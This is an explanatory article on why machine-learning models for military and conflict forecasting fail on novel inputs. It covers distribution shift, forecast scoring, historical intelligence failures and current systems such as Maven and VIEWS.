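# Machine learning failures on novel inputs and human oversight in military forecasting

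## What is military forecasting, and what part does machine learning play in it?

Military forecasting is the estimation of future events that matter to armed forces, such as whether a war will break out, where an attack will come, or how a campaign will go. Some forecasts support urgent warnings, while others inform slower decisions. *Helping Defense Planners Make More Informed Forecasts*, from the US think tank RAND, notes that choices about posture, training, recruiting and investment all rest on some estimate of how frequent armed conflicts will be. For most of history, people made such estimates by judgement. Over the last two decades or so, researchers have added machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. This method can use far more data than any analyst can, but it tends to do badly on cases unlike those it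 learned from.

In 2014 the jihadist group ISIS, which already held territory in Syria, advanced on the Iraqi city of Mosul. US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, expected the Iraqi army to repel an attack by a few thousand fighters. But the army's rolls included "ghost soldiers", who drew half their salaries in return for staying away from duty. Mosul fell, and tens of thousands of people died in the nine-month campaign to retake it. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, founders of a British decision-support consultancy, recount the case in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis to argue that AI would not have prevented the disaster.

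Their main reason is bad data. They argue that a model given the inflated rolls would have counted the same absent men, which seems right, although nobody ran such a model. Solly and Tarshish also argue that AI copes badly with new situations, where data are missing or unreliable, while experienced people adapt. Mosul is weak evidence for that, because the experienced people at Centcom also believed the numbers and so got it wrong. The problem there was false entries in a familiar kind of record rather than a truly unfamiliar case, so Mosul can't settle whether people handle unfamiliar cases better than machines.

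### What there is to forecast

Strategic warning means telling decision-makers, early enough for them to act, that a serious threat may be developing. The question is usually broad, such as whether a neighbour is preparing for war, and a correct answer is useless if it arrives too late. Conflict-risk forecasting is more routine. Every month, forecasters estimate how likely violence is, or how much of it there will be, in every country or district. Attack prediction is narrower, covering a particular place over the next few days. Once a war is under way, forecasters ask about its course, for example whether a ceasefire will hold or another state will join.

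Models that forecast further ahead tend to give vaguer output. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) sorts existing models by time window. Risk scores for whole countries cover years. Forecasts of how an expected event, such as an election, will turn out cover weeks or months. Predictions of where something will happen cover days or at most weeks, and developers apply them to small areas of high interest such as the Taiwan Strait. The long-range scores are of limited use because, as Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy point out, most policymakers don't need a model to learn that Denmark will probably be more stable than Niger in two years' time.

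Forecasting differs from target recognition, though the same headquarters may use AI for both. Software that finds a tank in a satellite picture classifies something that is already there, and an analyst can check the result against the picture. No one can check a forecast this way until the event has happened or failed to happen. Forecasting is also separate from deciding what to do. A commander who accepts a 30 percent chance of attack still has to weigh the drawbacks of mobilising against the harm of being caught unprepared. That chance might justify moving a field hospital but not calling up the reserves.

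### How a model arrives at a probability

Most statistical conflict models learn from labelled examples, a method called supervised learning. The builder assembles a table of past cases, the training data. Each row might describe one country in one month. The columns hold facts known at the time, such as recent deaths in fighting, infant mortality and whether peace talks were going on, and a last column records what happened next: 1 for violence, 0 for none. The model is a formula that turns the facts in a row into a number between 0 and 1. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the formula is

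p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where the x's are the facts and the w's are adjustable weights. The training program starts from arbitrary weights, compares p with the recorded outcome in the rows, shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until further shifts stop helping. The builder then tries the formula on rows held back from training. In use, this month's facts go in and a probability comes out.

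This procedure does not require an understanding of why wars start. The weights capture which facts accompanied violence in the table, and they apply to new cases only to the extent that the same process produces those cases. Statisticians call a change in that process distribution shift. Katayoun Kishi, chief data scientist at ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world, says in The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. That predictor does not help forecast conflict in a country that has long been at peace.

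Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word from everything before it, then train it further to answer questions. When asked for the probability that a government will fall by December, the model generates its whole reply, including the number, one fragment at a time. Forecasting researchers often supply it with recent news, have it write out its reasoning first, and average the numbers from several replies. The forecast may be good, because the training text contains a great deal of history and argument about how to forecast, but it doesn't come from a table of comparable cases that an analyst could inspect.

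### Scoring a forecast

A sensible starting point for any forecast is the base rate, which is how often the event happens in a comparable set of cases. Suppose war broke out in 5 of 1,000 country-months that began in peace. The base rate is then 0.5 percent. Someone who always answers "no war" is right in 99.5 percent of cases but never gives a warning, so accuracy alone is almost useless for judging these forecasts. Choosing the comparable set takes judgement, because the rate for all peaceful countries is surely lower than the rate for those with a hostile army on the border.

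Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, which is difficult for events as rare as wars. Good calibration is also not enough, because a forecaster who gave each of those 1,000 cases the base rate of 0.5 percent would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a dangerous case from a safe one.

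The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 that an attack will come this month scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the attack comes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Exaggerating a forecast makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17.

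Rare events make the average hard to interpret, though. In the example with five wars, a forecaster who gives 0.005 every time earns a Brier score of about 0.005, which looks very good. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.2 to 25 cases and 0 to the rest, and all five wars fall among the 25. That list would be useful to any foreign ministry, yet its score of 0.004 is only about 0.001 better than that of the first forecaster, who gave no warning at all. A low average score for a conflict model therefore means little without knowing how the model did on the onsets.

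### Military use in late 2026

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, does little machine forecasting. All US combatant commands use it to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen explain that the software combines many feeds on one map; Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images, people check the marks, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. Palantir's six baseline capabilities include battlespace and target management, planning, image detection, generative AI and sharing intelligence with allies. Forecasting is not on the list, although Palantir does not present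 it as complete. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was still working to include modelling and simulation.

In the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, Centcom used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that its main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports. A Pentagon spokesperson gave a similar description in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* and added that Maven can draft possible courses of action. Drafting them probably involves some forecasting, even if it isn't labelled as such, because any course of action assumes something about what the enemy will do. The Pentagon declined to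 give Breaking Defense specific examples from the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how accurate those assumptions were.

New models are also arriving quickly. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and that in May, after a dispute with Anthropic, it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. They argue that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate the models has not grown as quickly.

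NATO's version of Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, with clearance to run on the alliance's classified network, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. In an exercise that year, the centre used it to automate the opposing force's responses. This simulates an opponent for training, which is well short of predicting a real one. Everyone in Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its missions, now has access, but Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that mid-ranking officers would rather stick with PowerPoint.

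Forecasting itself happens in smaller, less conspicuous projects. The Economist describes a "prediction hub" at the German armed forces' university in Munich that is meant to serve the defence ministry and is adding image analysis to its inputs. Analysts at the university were already building a forecasting tool for the ministry in 2021, when PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* compared it to PREVIEW, a German government system that lists countries at risk of violence each quarter. Håvard Hegre of the Peace Research Institute Oslo has trained NATO officials on VIEWS, a conflict-forecasting model that the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service also use. At the Swiss defence department's research arm, Voutaz, who wrote *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (2026), is working on methods to detect early signs of riots, wars and revolutions.

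RAND's Integrated Strategic Forecasting is harder to classify. The Economist calls it an AI forecasting system and obtained from it a 20 percent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe the underlying method as scenario planning plus crowdsourced forecasting, which combines many people's probabilities into one estimate. Some of what is called machine forecasting may therefore depend heavily on human judgment.

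Practitioners are more cautious about prediction than about other military uses of AI. Mitchell reports in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (2026) that Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in US Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that AI had proved useful in target recognition but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that his team finds three public models useful once a conflict has begun but unreliable at predicting the start of a new one. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that forecasting supplement, rather than replace, the established methods of intelligence analysis.

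### The SCSP and CETaS study

The broadest survey of opinion in the field is the April 2025 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of academic and unpublished or semi-official literature, looked at commercial tools, and interviewed academics, industry specialists, and people in the British and American governments who make or use conflict models. They concluded that no AI system could consistently and accurately predict geopolitical flashpoints or forecast their consequences. This conclusion reflects what informed people believed, as they did not score models on a common set of questions. Many of the study's individual claims rest on a single interview.

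They give two main obstacles, the first of which is scarce and inconsistent data. Weather forecasters also face rare events, but a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which they know a great deal about. Rare political events have no common equivalent to learn from. Most repositories of conflict cases hold dozens or at best hundreds of samples, far short of the tens of thousands wanted. In some regions nobody collects the data at all, and few people anywhere systematically record what keeps a shaky country stable. The importance of each factor also varies by country. Bread subsidies matter more to unrest in Egypt, and oil matters more in Nigeria.

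The other obstacle is that wars and revolutions can depend on the decisions of individuals. A leader may act on impulse or set out to deceive, and even good secret intelligence may not reveal what the leader intends. Some of the people who matter are people nobody was monitoring, like the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. So Balakrishnan and colleagues expect AI to be better at tracking the conditions that make conflict likely, and at working through possible outcomes right after a shock, than at predicting when violence will start.

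The study also cites two successes: the company Rhombus Power's "reportedly accurate predictions" of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and predictions of Taliban attacks in Afghanistan by a US military system called Raven Sentry. It presents these as demonstrating clear advantages for AI in forecasting. But it gives no count of false alarms or missed attacks for either system, so readers cannot calculate a Brier score or a similar measure. A system can predict one invasion correctly and still be unreliable, so the two cases don't contradict the study's general verdict or do much to soften it.

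SCSP and CETaS do not appear to have revised that verdict, and still present the study with the statement that current systems struggle to predict unforeseen flashpoints reliably. Its interviews date from the autumn and early winter of 2024, though, and language models have improved enormously since then. The study itself predicted that the technology would change fast. One of its reasons for keeping people involved, separate from raw ability, comes from an academic who said that current systems tend to treat a new war like the last one they trained on, and that human experts have to correct for this.

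## Why do models fail on inputs unlike their training data?

Training a model on past cases makes sense only if future cases resemble them. Each row of the training table pairs a set of facts, x, with an outcome, y. The standard assumption in statistics is that one process produces both the training rows and the cases the model is later used on, drawing each pair independently from the same probability distribution, P(x, y). The builder wants a low average error over everything the process might produce, but can only measure the average over the rows at hand. If there are enough rows and the process doesn't change, the two averages will be close, which is why a score on rows held back from training can predict performance in use.

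If later cases come from a different distribution, Q(x, y), the held-back score is still a fair estimate of the model's error under P, but not of its error under Q. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving each old row the weight Q(x, y)/P(x, y), so that rows typical of the new conditions count for more. They need to know Q, and the method fails where P is zero because there are no old rows to weight. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when old and new inputs don't overlap, the usual measure of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes isn't well defined. For example, a country that has never had an invasion fleet off its coast has no old relation between fleets and landings to compare with a new one.

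### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) distinguishes changes in P(x) (covariate shift), P(y) (label shift) and P(y|x) (concept shift). P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome y given the facts x, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome given the input, P(y|x), does not. Suppose a neighbour that used to hold two large exercises a year near the border now holds ten, and each is no more likely than before to end in an attack. If a model had estimated that likelihood correctly, its estimates would still be correct. But models usually fit best where they have the most training data, so the model may have been badly wrong about large exercises all along. Such errors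 would have had little effect on its overall accuracy while large exercises were rare, but these exercises are now most of the cases it forecasts.

In label shift, the base rate changes. Suppose a truce collapses and the share of months with an attack rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, while each attack still follows the same signs as before. Every forecast is then too low by a predictable amount. Bayes' rule corrects each forecast by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old, (0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.01/0.99), or about 5.2. A forecast of 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, should rise to about 37 percent. This is the easiest shift to repair if somebody knows the new base rate, but probably nobody does in the first months after the truce collapses.

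Concept shift occurs when the same signs come to indicate a different outcome. For example, reserve call-ups and field hospitals near the border used to indicate an exercise, but under a new leader they indicate an invasion. The inputs look ordinary, so nothing about them would alert an analyst.

Real changes often mix the three kinds of shift. The jump from 10 to 37 percent is a change in P(y|x), although it comes from the base rate alone. The TableShift paper warns that its measures of each shift are approximate and can't establish which one made a model perform worse.

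### The troop build-up

Concept shift is the most dangerous of the three for strategic warning, and a small example shows how much damage it can do. A model has seen 100 troop build-ups, of which 10 led to an attack, so it gives each new build-up a 10 percent chance. If q is the true rate and f the forecast, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove without more information. The second is the penalty for using the wrong rate. While the true rate stays at 10 percent, the penalty is zero and the score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

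If the opponent's intentions change and the true rate becomes 60 percent, the model still forecasts 10 percent because the build-ups look the same. Its expected score is 0.24 + (0.1 − 0.6)² = 0.49, where lower is better. The best possible forecast, 60 percent, would score 0.24. The model's training has therefore made it much less accurate than a constant forecast of 50 percent, which would score 0.25.

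Israeli military intelligence had a similar failure in 1973. That spring, a highly placed Egyptian source warned that war would begin in mid-May. Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence put the probability very low and was right, as the Egyptian exercise ended without an attack. On 3 October, with Egyptian forces again massing at the Suez Canal, the directorate's head of research told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that this was an exercise and reminded her that his directorate had been right in May. Egypt and Syria attacked three days later. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that Israeli analysts believed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not fight without long-range bombers and Scud missiles. But between May and October, Sadat had decided that Soviet surface-to-air missiles gave enough cover for a shallow advance into Sinai.

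The case is an imperfect example because the signs themselves had changed on the Syrian front. Forward tanks had increased from about 250 around the time of the May scare to 850, and missile batteries from 2 to 31. The directorate explained these increases away too. The forecasters were also people, so the episode illustrates the shift without showing how a machine would have handled it. But a model trained on earlier canal exercises would have had the same misleading record to learn from.

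### How a fitted model goes wrong

The simplest mechanism is extrapolation. A fitted formula returns a number for any input, including inputs far outside the data. Suppose a logistic regression, trained on build-ups of up to 40,000 troops, ends up as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + 0.05 × thousands of troops))

This gives 12 percent at 40,000 troops and 99.6 percent at 190,000, though every build-up in the table was less than a quarter of that larger size. A decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no thresholds, might put every build-up above 35,000 in its last branch and assign them all the average rate for that branch, so 190,000 troops would also get about 12 percent. The steep curve may be closer to the truth here, but that is a judgement about armies and can't be drawn from the data.

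Theory offers few guarantees about how models perform outside the range of their training data. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves guarantees for the type of network behind most language models, but only for test cases within the range covered by pretraining. In *Forecasting with Machine Learning*, a briefing from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Jain and Dennis (2022) say that one common problem in defence forecasting is that models train well but extrapolate badly.

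Models also pick up accidental correlations, patterns that hold in the training data for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In a well-known case from the late 1990s, Lincoln Laboratory simulated a typical US Air Force computer network, mixed in attacks and recorded nine weeks of traffic, according to OpenML, a repository of machine-learning datasets. FKIE-CAD's *KDD Cup 1999* notes that one could often pick out attack traffic in the original simulated data just from its "time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet of data may travel. This was an artefact of the simulation, so a detector that relied on it would do very well on rows held back for testing, which contain the same artefact, but could fail on a real network.

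Models can easily make the same mistake with conflict data. If a neighbouring country holds military exercises every autumn, a model may learn that autumn build-ups are harmless. That rule works until the country attacks in autumn. Testing the model on held-back data from the training years would not reveal the problem, because the rule is correct for those years too.

A model may also fail because its data leave out a variable that affects the outcome. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that concept shift is common in tabular data and suggests that uncollected variables are often the reason. In the troop example, the missing variable is the opponent's intention. Suppose 80 percent of build-ups lead to an attack when the opponent intends to fight, and none do when it is bluffing. If 10 percent of all build-ups lead to an attack, the opponent intended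 to fight in one of every eight. If 60 percent do, it intended to fight in three of every four. The attack rate rises only because the opponent intends to fight more often, and the link between intention and attack stays the same. In data that cover only troops, however, this looks like a change in the link between build-ups and attacks.

Finally, past data may not be enough to choose between models. The regression and the tree above could fit every build-up up to 40,000 about equally well and still differ by nearly 90 percentage points on the next one. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, observed a milder version of this in loan data. They tested general-purpose models that are pretrained on many tables and then applied to a new one without further training. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance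 that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models all scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on familiar borrowers, which would have given a buyer little reason to prefer one over another, but their scores spread further apart on borrowers from a shifted population.

### Why war makes shift worse

All of this can happen to a model that predicts loan repayments, but war adds other difficulties, starting with the small number of cases. The SCSP and CETaS study found that conflict datasets often hold only dozens or hundreds of examples. If 10 of 100 build-ups led to attacks, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 6 to 17 percent. An analyst who suspects that five kinds of build-up carry different risks might split the data into groups of 20 with two attacks in each, but the interval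 for each group would then run from about 3 to 30 percent. Groups this small leave too little data to learn from, but combining unlike cases hides shift.

Other military research describes the same limit. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a RAND volume on aircraft maintenance, warns that algorithms could not learn anything useful if records of parts failures were divided among depots and bases. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish dissertation by a former naval officer, argues that data, more than algorithms, are the main constraint on military AI. In one of its studies, models failed on sonar images because the sensor data were poor.

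New weapons and tactics make some of these scarce cases obsolete. In 1973, Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles let its army consider crossing the Suez Canal without air superiority, so earlier build-ups became a worse guide to whether it would attack. A narrowly trained Air Force model for target recognition offers a rough parallel. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* quotes Major General Simpson as saying the model was accurate "maybe about 25% of the time" and yet "confidently wrong". HotHardware blames inadequate training rather than the algorithm.

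Models can also fail because an opponent chooses inputs to deceive them. After seeing signs x, the odds of attack should equal the prior odds multiplied by P(x|attack)/P(x|no attack). An attacker who copies an exercise pushes that ratio towards 1. At 1, the signs carry no information and the best forecast is the base rate, but a model trained before the deception still applies the old ratio. In 1973, Egypt convincingly disguised its attack preparations as an exercise. Brookings describes an exercise that the Egyptian press had announced for 1 to 7 October, with call-ups and cancelled leave, and that most of the participating soldiers believed was real. Israel later questioned 4,000 prisoners and found that only one had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th, while 95 percent had learned of it on the morning of the 6th, so informants in the ranks would mostly have confirmed the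 cover story.

Machine forecasting may invite more deception. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit deception, and US opponents have every reason to do the same. *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022), a Marine Corps officer's introduction to AI, warns that many AI systems fail when data is scarce or tainted and may become predictable to an adversary.

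An opponent who learns what a model responds to can also adapt in simple ways. If 30,000 troops trigger an alert, the opponent can stop at 29,000. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that affect what they predict, describes bank customers who rearrange their finances to get better scores from a credit-scoring model until the model no longer works. Malware authors adapt to detectors in the same way. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android malware built to study change over time, cites a trojan that scrambles the file describing its contents, and finds that such tactics shift the features that detectors depend on.

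A forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it, even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance if the defender stays at peacetime readiness and a 10 percent chance if it mobilises, and the defender mobilises whenever the forecast reaches 30 percent. Any forecast of 30 percent or more leads to mobilisation, which makes the true chance 10 percent, and any lower forecast leads to inaction, which makes it 60 percent, so no forecast can match the true chance. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible for much the same reason.

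That paper proves that one can nevertheless always find calibrated predictions efficiently, but adds that they aren't always desirable. In the example, a forecaster could announce 29 percent in 40 percent of crises and 31 percent in the rest, and the defender would mobilise only in the second group. Attacks would follow 60 percent of crises in the first group and 10 percent in the second, so the overall attack rate would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 percent. Anyone who rounded the forecasts to 30 percent would find them perfectly calibrated, but the country would be deciding more or less at random whether to mobilise.

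It is better to forecast the chance of attack separately for each response, such as 60 percent if the defender waits and 10 percent if it mobilises. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that conditioning on the response can remove the circularity, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. This condition is hard to meet in a crisis because an opponent may react directly to a published warning. Each warning that prevents an attack also adds a case of "build-up, no attack" to the data, and a model later trained on these cases without data on mobilisation will underestimate how dangerous build-ups are.

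### Measurements of the fall

Researchers have measured distribution shift more thoroughly in cybersecurity than in war. Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because attackers there also adapt, but records are plentiful. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study requested by the US Air Force, examines network intrusion detection and malware identification. It recommends segmentation tests, in which an analyst divides a dataset, for instance by date, trains a model on one part and tests it on another. The analyst can then measure how quickly performance falls as the data age, called the "data decay rate", and use it to estimate how long the system can serve before it needs complete retraining.

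They also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a second check. For one feature, such as the length of a connection, it takes the share of cases at or below each value in the old data and in the new data, and finds the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

A gap too large to be due to chance indicates that the feature's distribution has changed. But a test run on inputs can only detect changes in the inputs, so it would find nothing in the troop example, where the build-ups look the same before and after the opponent changes its mind.

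RAND found distributional shift in standard datasets for both tasks, though how easy it is to detect depends on the dataset. Its most important finding for forecasting is that the age of the data matters as well as their quality. When only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits how good the model can get. Network defenders constantly collect new records, but a conflict forecaster who discards everything before the last major change in warfare may have only a handful of wars left to train on.

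Recent studies have measured this problem on similar tasks. Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, tested three common types of intrusion detector on two benchmarks. On familiar data, the average calibration error was at most 0.007. On the benchmark whose test set contains new types of attack, it rose to between 0.170 and 0.209, and the detectors labelled many new attacks as normal traffic with high confidence. On the other benchmark, where the categories of attack stayed the same, the error rose only to between 0.025 and 0.068. New types of attack therefore seem to worsen calibration a great deal, though the two benchmarks will differ in other ways too.

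The passage of time alone also makes models less accurate. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) divides Android malware by year and compares models trained and tested on the same year, models tested on other years without an update, and models retrained on all the data accumulated so far. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and test years grew. Retraining reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

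Performance losses can be much smaller on ordinary tabular data. Loza and colleagues tested nine pretrained models on three tasks: predicting loan repayment, predicting which American children had high blood lead levels, and predicting voter turnout in the southern states from data on the rest of the country. ROC-AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest losses on the lead task, where the shift was between households at different poverty levels. It is fairly clear that performance fell overall, but the details are less certain. They report that no model did as well on shifted data as on familiar data, yet their breakdown by type of pretraining includes a few slight improvements. The familiar test set for loans held only 278 cases, so small differences on that task may be noise.

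These figures probably understate the problem for anyone who needs probabilities, because ROC-AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. If the base rate rises fivefold and nothing else changes, the score stays the same, but the model still predicts 10 percent for a case whose probability is now 37 percent.

At the other extreme, *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) moved the average of its inputs by five standard deviations and changed their spread. The squared error of the larger of two versions of one network rose 48-fold, though it varied widely, at 165 give or take 123. Few real shifts are this large. There is no typical increase in error, because the increase depends mostly on what changed and by how much, which a forecaster facing a novel crisis doesn't know.

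### What more data can and can't repair

Larger and more varied training data can partly remedy this problem. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually worsening disturbances, larger models lost less accuracy. The paper attributes this to their higher accuracy on ordinary images rather than to their size. Models that did better on ordinary images tended to do better on disturbed ones too, and Loza and colleagues found a similar correlation. They also found that models pretrained on real tables did slightly better on shifted data than models pretrained on synthetic ones, with median scores of about 0.78 and 0.77. But the real-data models' scores fell more between familiar and shifted data, by an average of 0.019 compared with 0.012, so their lead came from higher scores on familiar data.

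How much pretraining helps depends on what changes between the old data and the new. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) provides a fairly clean comparison, using neural networks that stand in for slow airflow simulations. In one test, only the shapes changed. In another, the modelling of how smooth flow becomes turbulent also changed, which alters the airflow that a given shape produces. Pretraining helped in both tests, but less in the second. With 1,000 new examples to learn from, a network without pretraining made 1.65 times the error of a pretrained one on surface pressure in the first test and 1.43 times in the second. The benefit was also smaller in the second test for lift, pitching moment and the flow field.

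Models show much the same pattern on tables of ordinary records. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN v2, a pretrained model for tables, with XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees. Both were more accurate on datasets where only the inputs had changed than on datasets where the meaning of the inputs had changed. XGBoost led in both settings, by a smaller margin when only the inputs had changed.

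More varied training data can make a novel input familiar. A model trained on build-ups of 5,000 to 200,000 troops on many borders no longer needs to extrapolate to 190,000. Accidental correlations also weaken, because a pattern peculiar to one country's exercises is unlikely to hold in forty others. But a bigger archive doesn't correct for a change in the base rate, because it improves the estimate of the old rate and the correction requires the current one.

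More of the same data does not help a model when P(y|x) changes. If the model in the troop example had 10,000 past build-ups instead of 100, 1,000 of them followed by attacks, its estimate would narrow to 10 percent, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points. It would still score 0.49 when the true rate moved to 60 percent. A new variable could help if it recorded something close to intention, such as whether the opponent was calling in blood supplies. Intelligence collectors would have to gather that information, and a deceptive opponent will try to fake or hide it.

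A model can fail when the relation between its inputs and the outcomes it predicts changes after training, which is called concept shift. It may then have to learn the new relation from new outcomes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that dealing with concept shift must involve a later phase of learning, possibly from freshly labelled examples. In their briefing, Jain and Dennis match several forecasting problems with machine-learning remedies, but for drifting distributions they write only "Depends on the Situation".

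For rare events this phase is slow and dangerous. Suppose the opponent stages ten more build-ups after its change of mind, and six lead to attacks. Retraining on the whole record gives 16 attacks in 110 cases, or 14.5 percent, and an expected score of about 0.45, hardly an improvement. An analyst who used only the latest ten cases would do far better, with an expected score of about 0.26 even after allowing for the small sample. But the country would already have suffered the six attacks, and someone would first have had to decide that the old cases no longer counted.

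## How well do statistical conflict models foresee new wars?

Statistical models are fairly good at predicting that a current conflict will continue but poor at predicting the start of a new one. The evidence for this is good because conflict researchers publish many forecasts in advance and score them later. Much of it comes from VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run together.

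### How VIEWS makes a forecast

VIEWS forecasts conflict deaths for countries worldwide and for 13,110 smaller cells covering Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 kilometres square near the equator. For each country or cell, the model estimates how many people will die in a given month in state-based conflict, meaning fighting that involves at least one government. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group, supplies the actual counts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that these counts are zero in 87 percent of country-months and about 99 percent of cell-months.

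In lecture slides, Hegre (2023) lists the predictors for countries, which include past violence at many time lags, conflict in neighbouring countries, political institutions, economic development and topics in the news.

Researchers test conflict models on years later than the training data. Testing on randomly chosen months would be too easy, because a model that had seen a war's January and March could fill in February. To forecast 2018, the model gets data only up to October 2017, and the two-month gap imitates the delay before real data become available. Models that forecast further ahead must learn from older examples. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model for each number of months ahead. The one that forecasts December 2018 from October 2017 learns from pairs of months 14 months apart. Its latest training pair starts in August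 2016, because the outcomes 14 months after any later month aren't yet known.

### Why recent violence dominates

Infant mortality and the type of government barely change from month to month, so they can help identify which countries are dangerous but not when. For many countries, local or monthly figures don't exist or arrive too late. Mittermaier and colleagues explain that recorded violence is therefore often the only detailed predictor that varies enough to be useful. It also stands in for unmeasured causes, since whatever started last month's fighting is usually still there.

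*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tests how well past violence alone predicts future violence. Its neural network, HydraNet, learns from how violence has spread and recurred, without political or economic data. It still beat the 2020 version of VIEWS, which used such data, for all three types of violence tested. The comparison used average precision, which is high when the cases a model ranks as most dangerous do turn violent. VIEWS has changed since 2020, so the result doesn't show that HydraNet would beat the current version, but it suggests that the political and economic data added little.

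Models that rely on past violence can easily forecast that a war will continue. In 2020, VIEWS forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo (Hegre 2020), a sensible forecast that anyone following those countries would already have expected. But in a country long at peace, every measure of past violence is zero, whether war is a month or ten years away.

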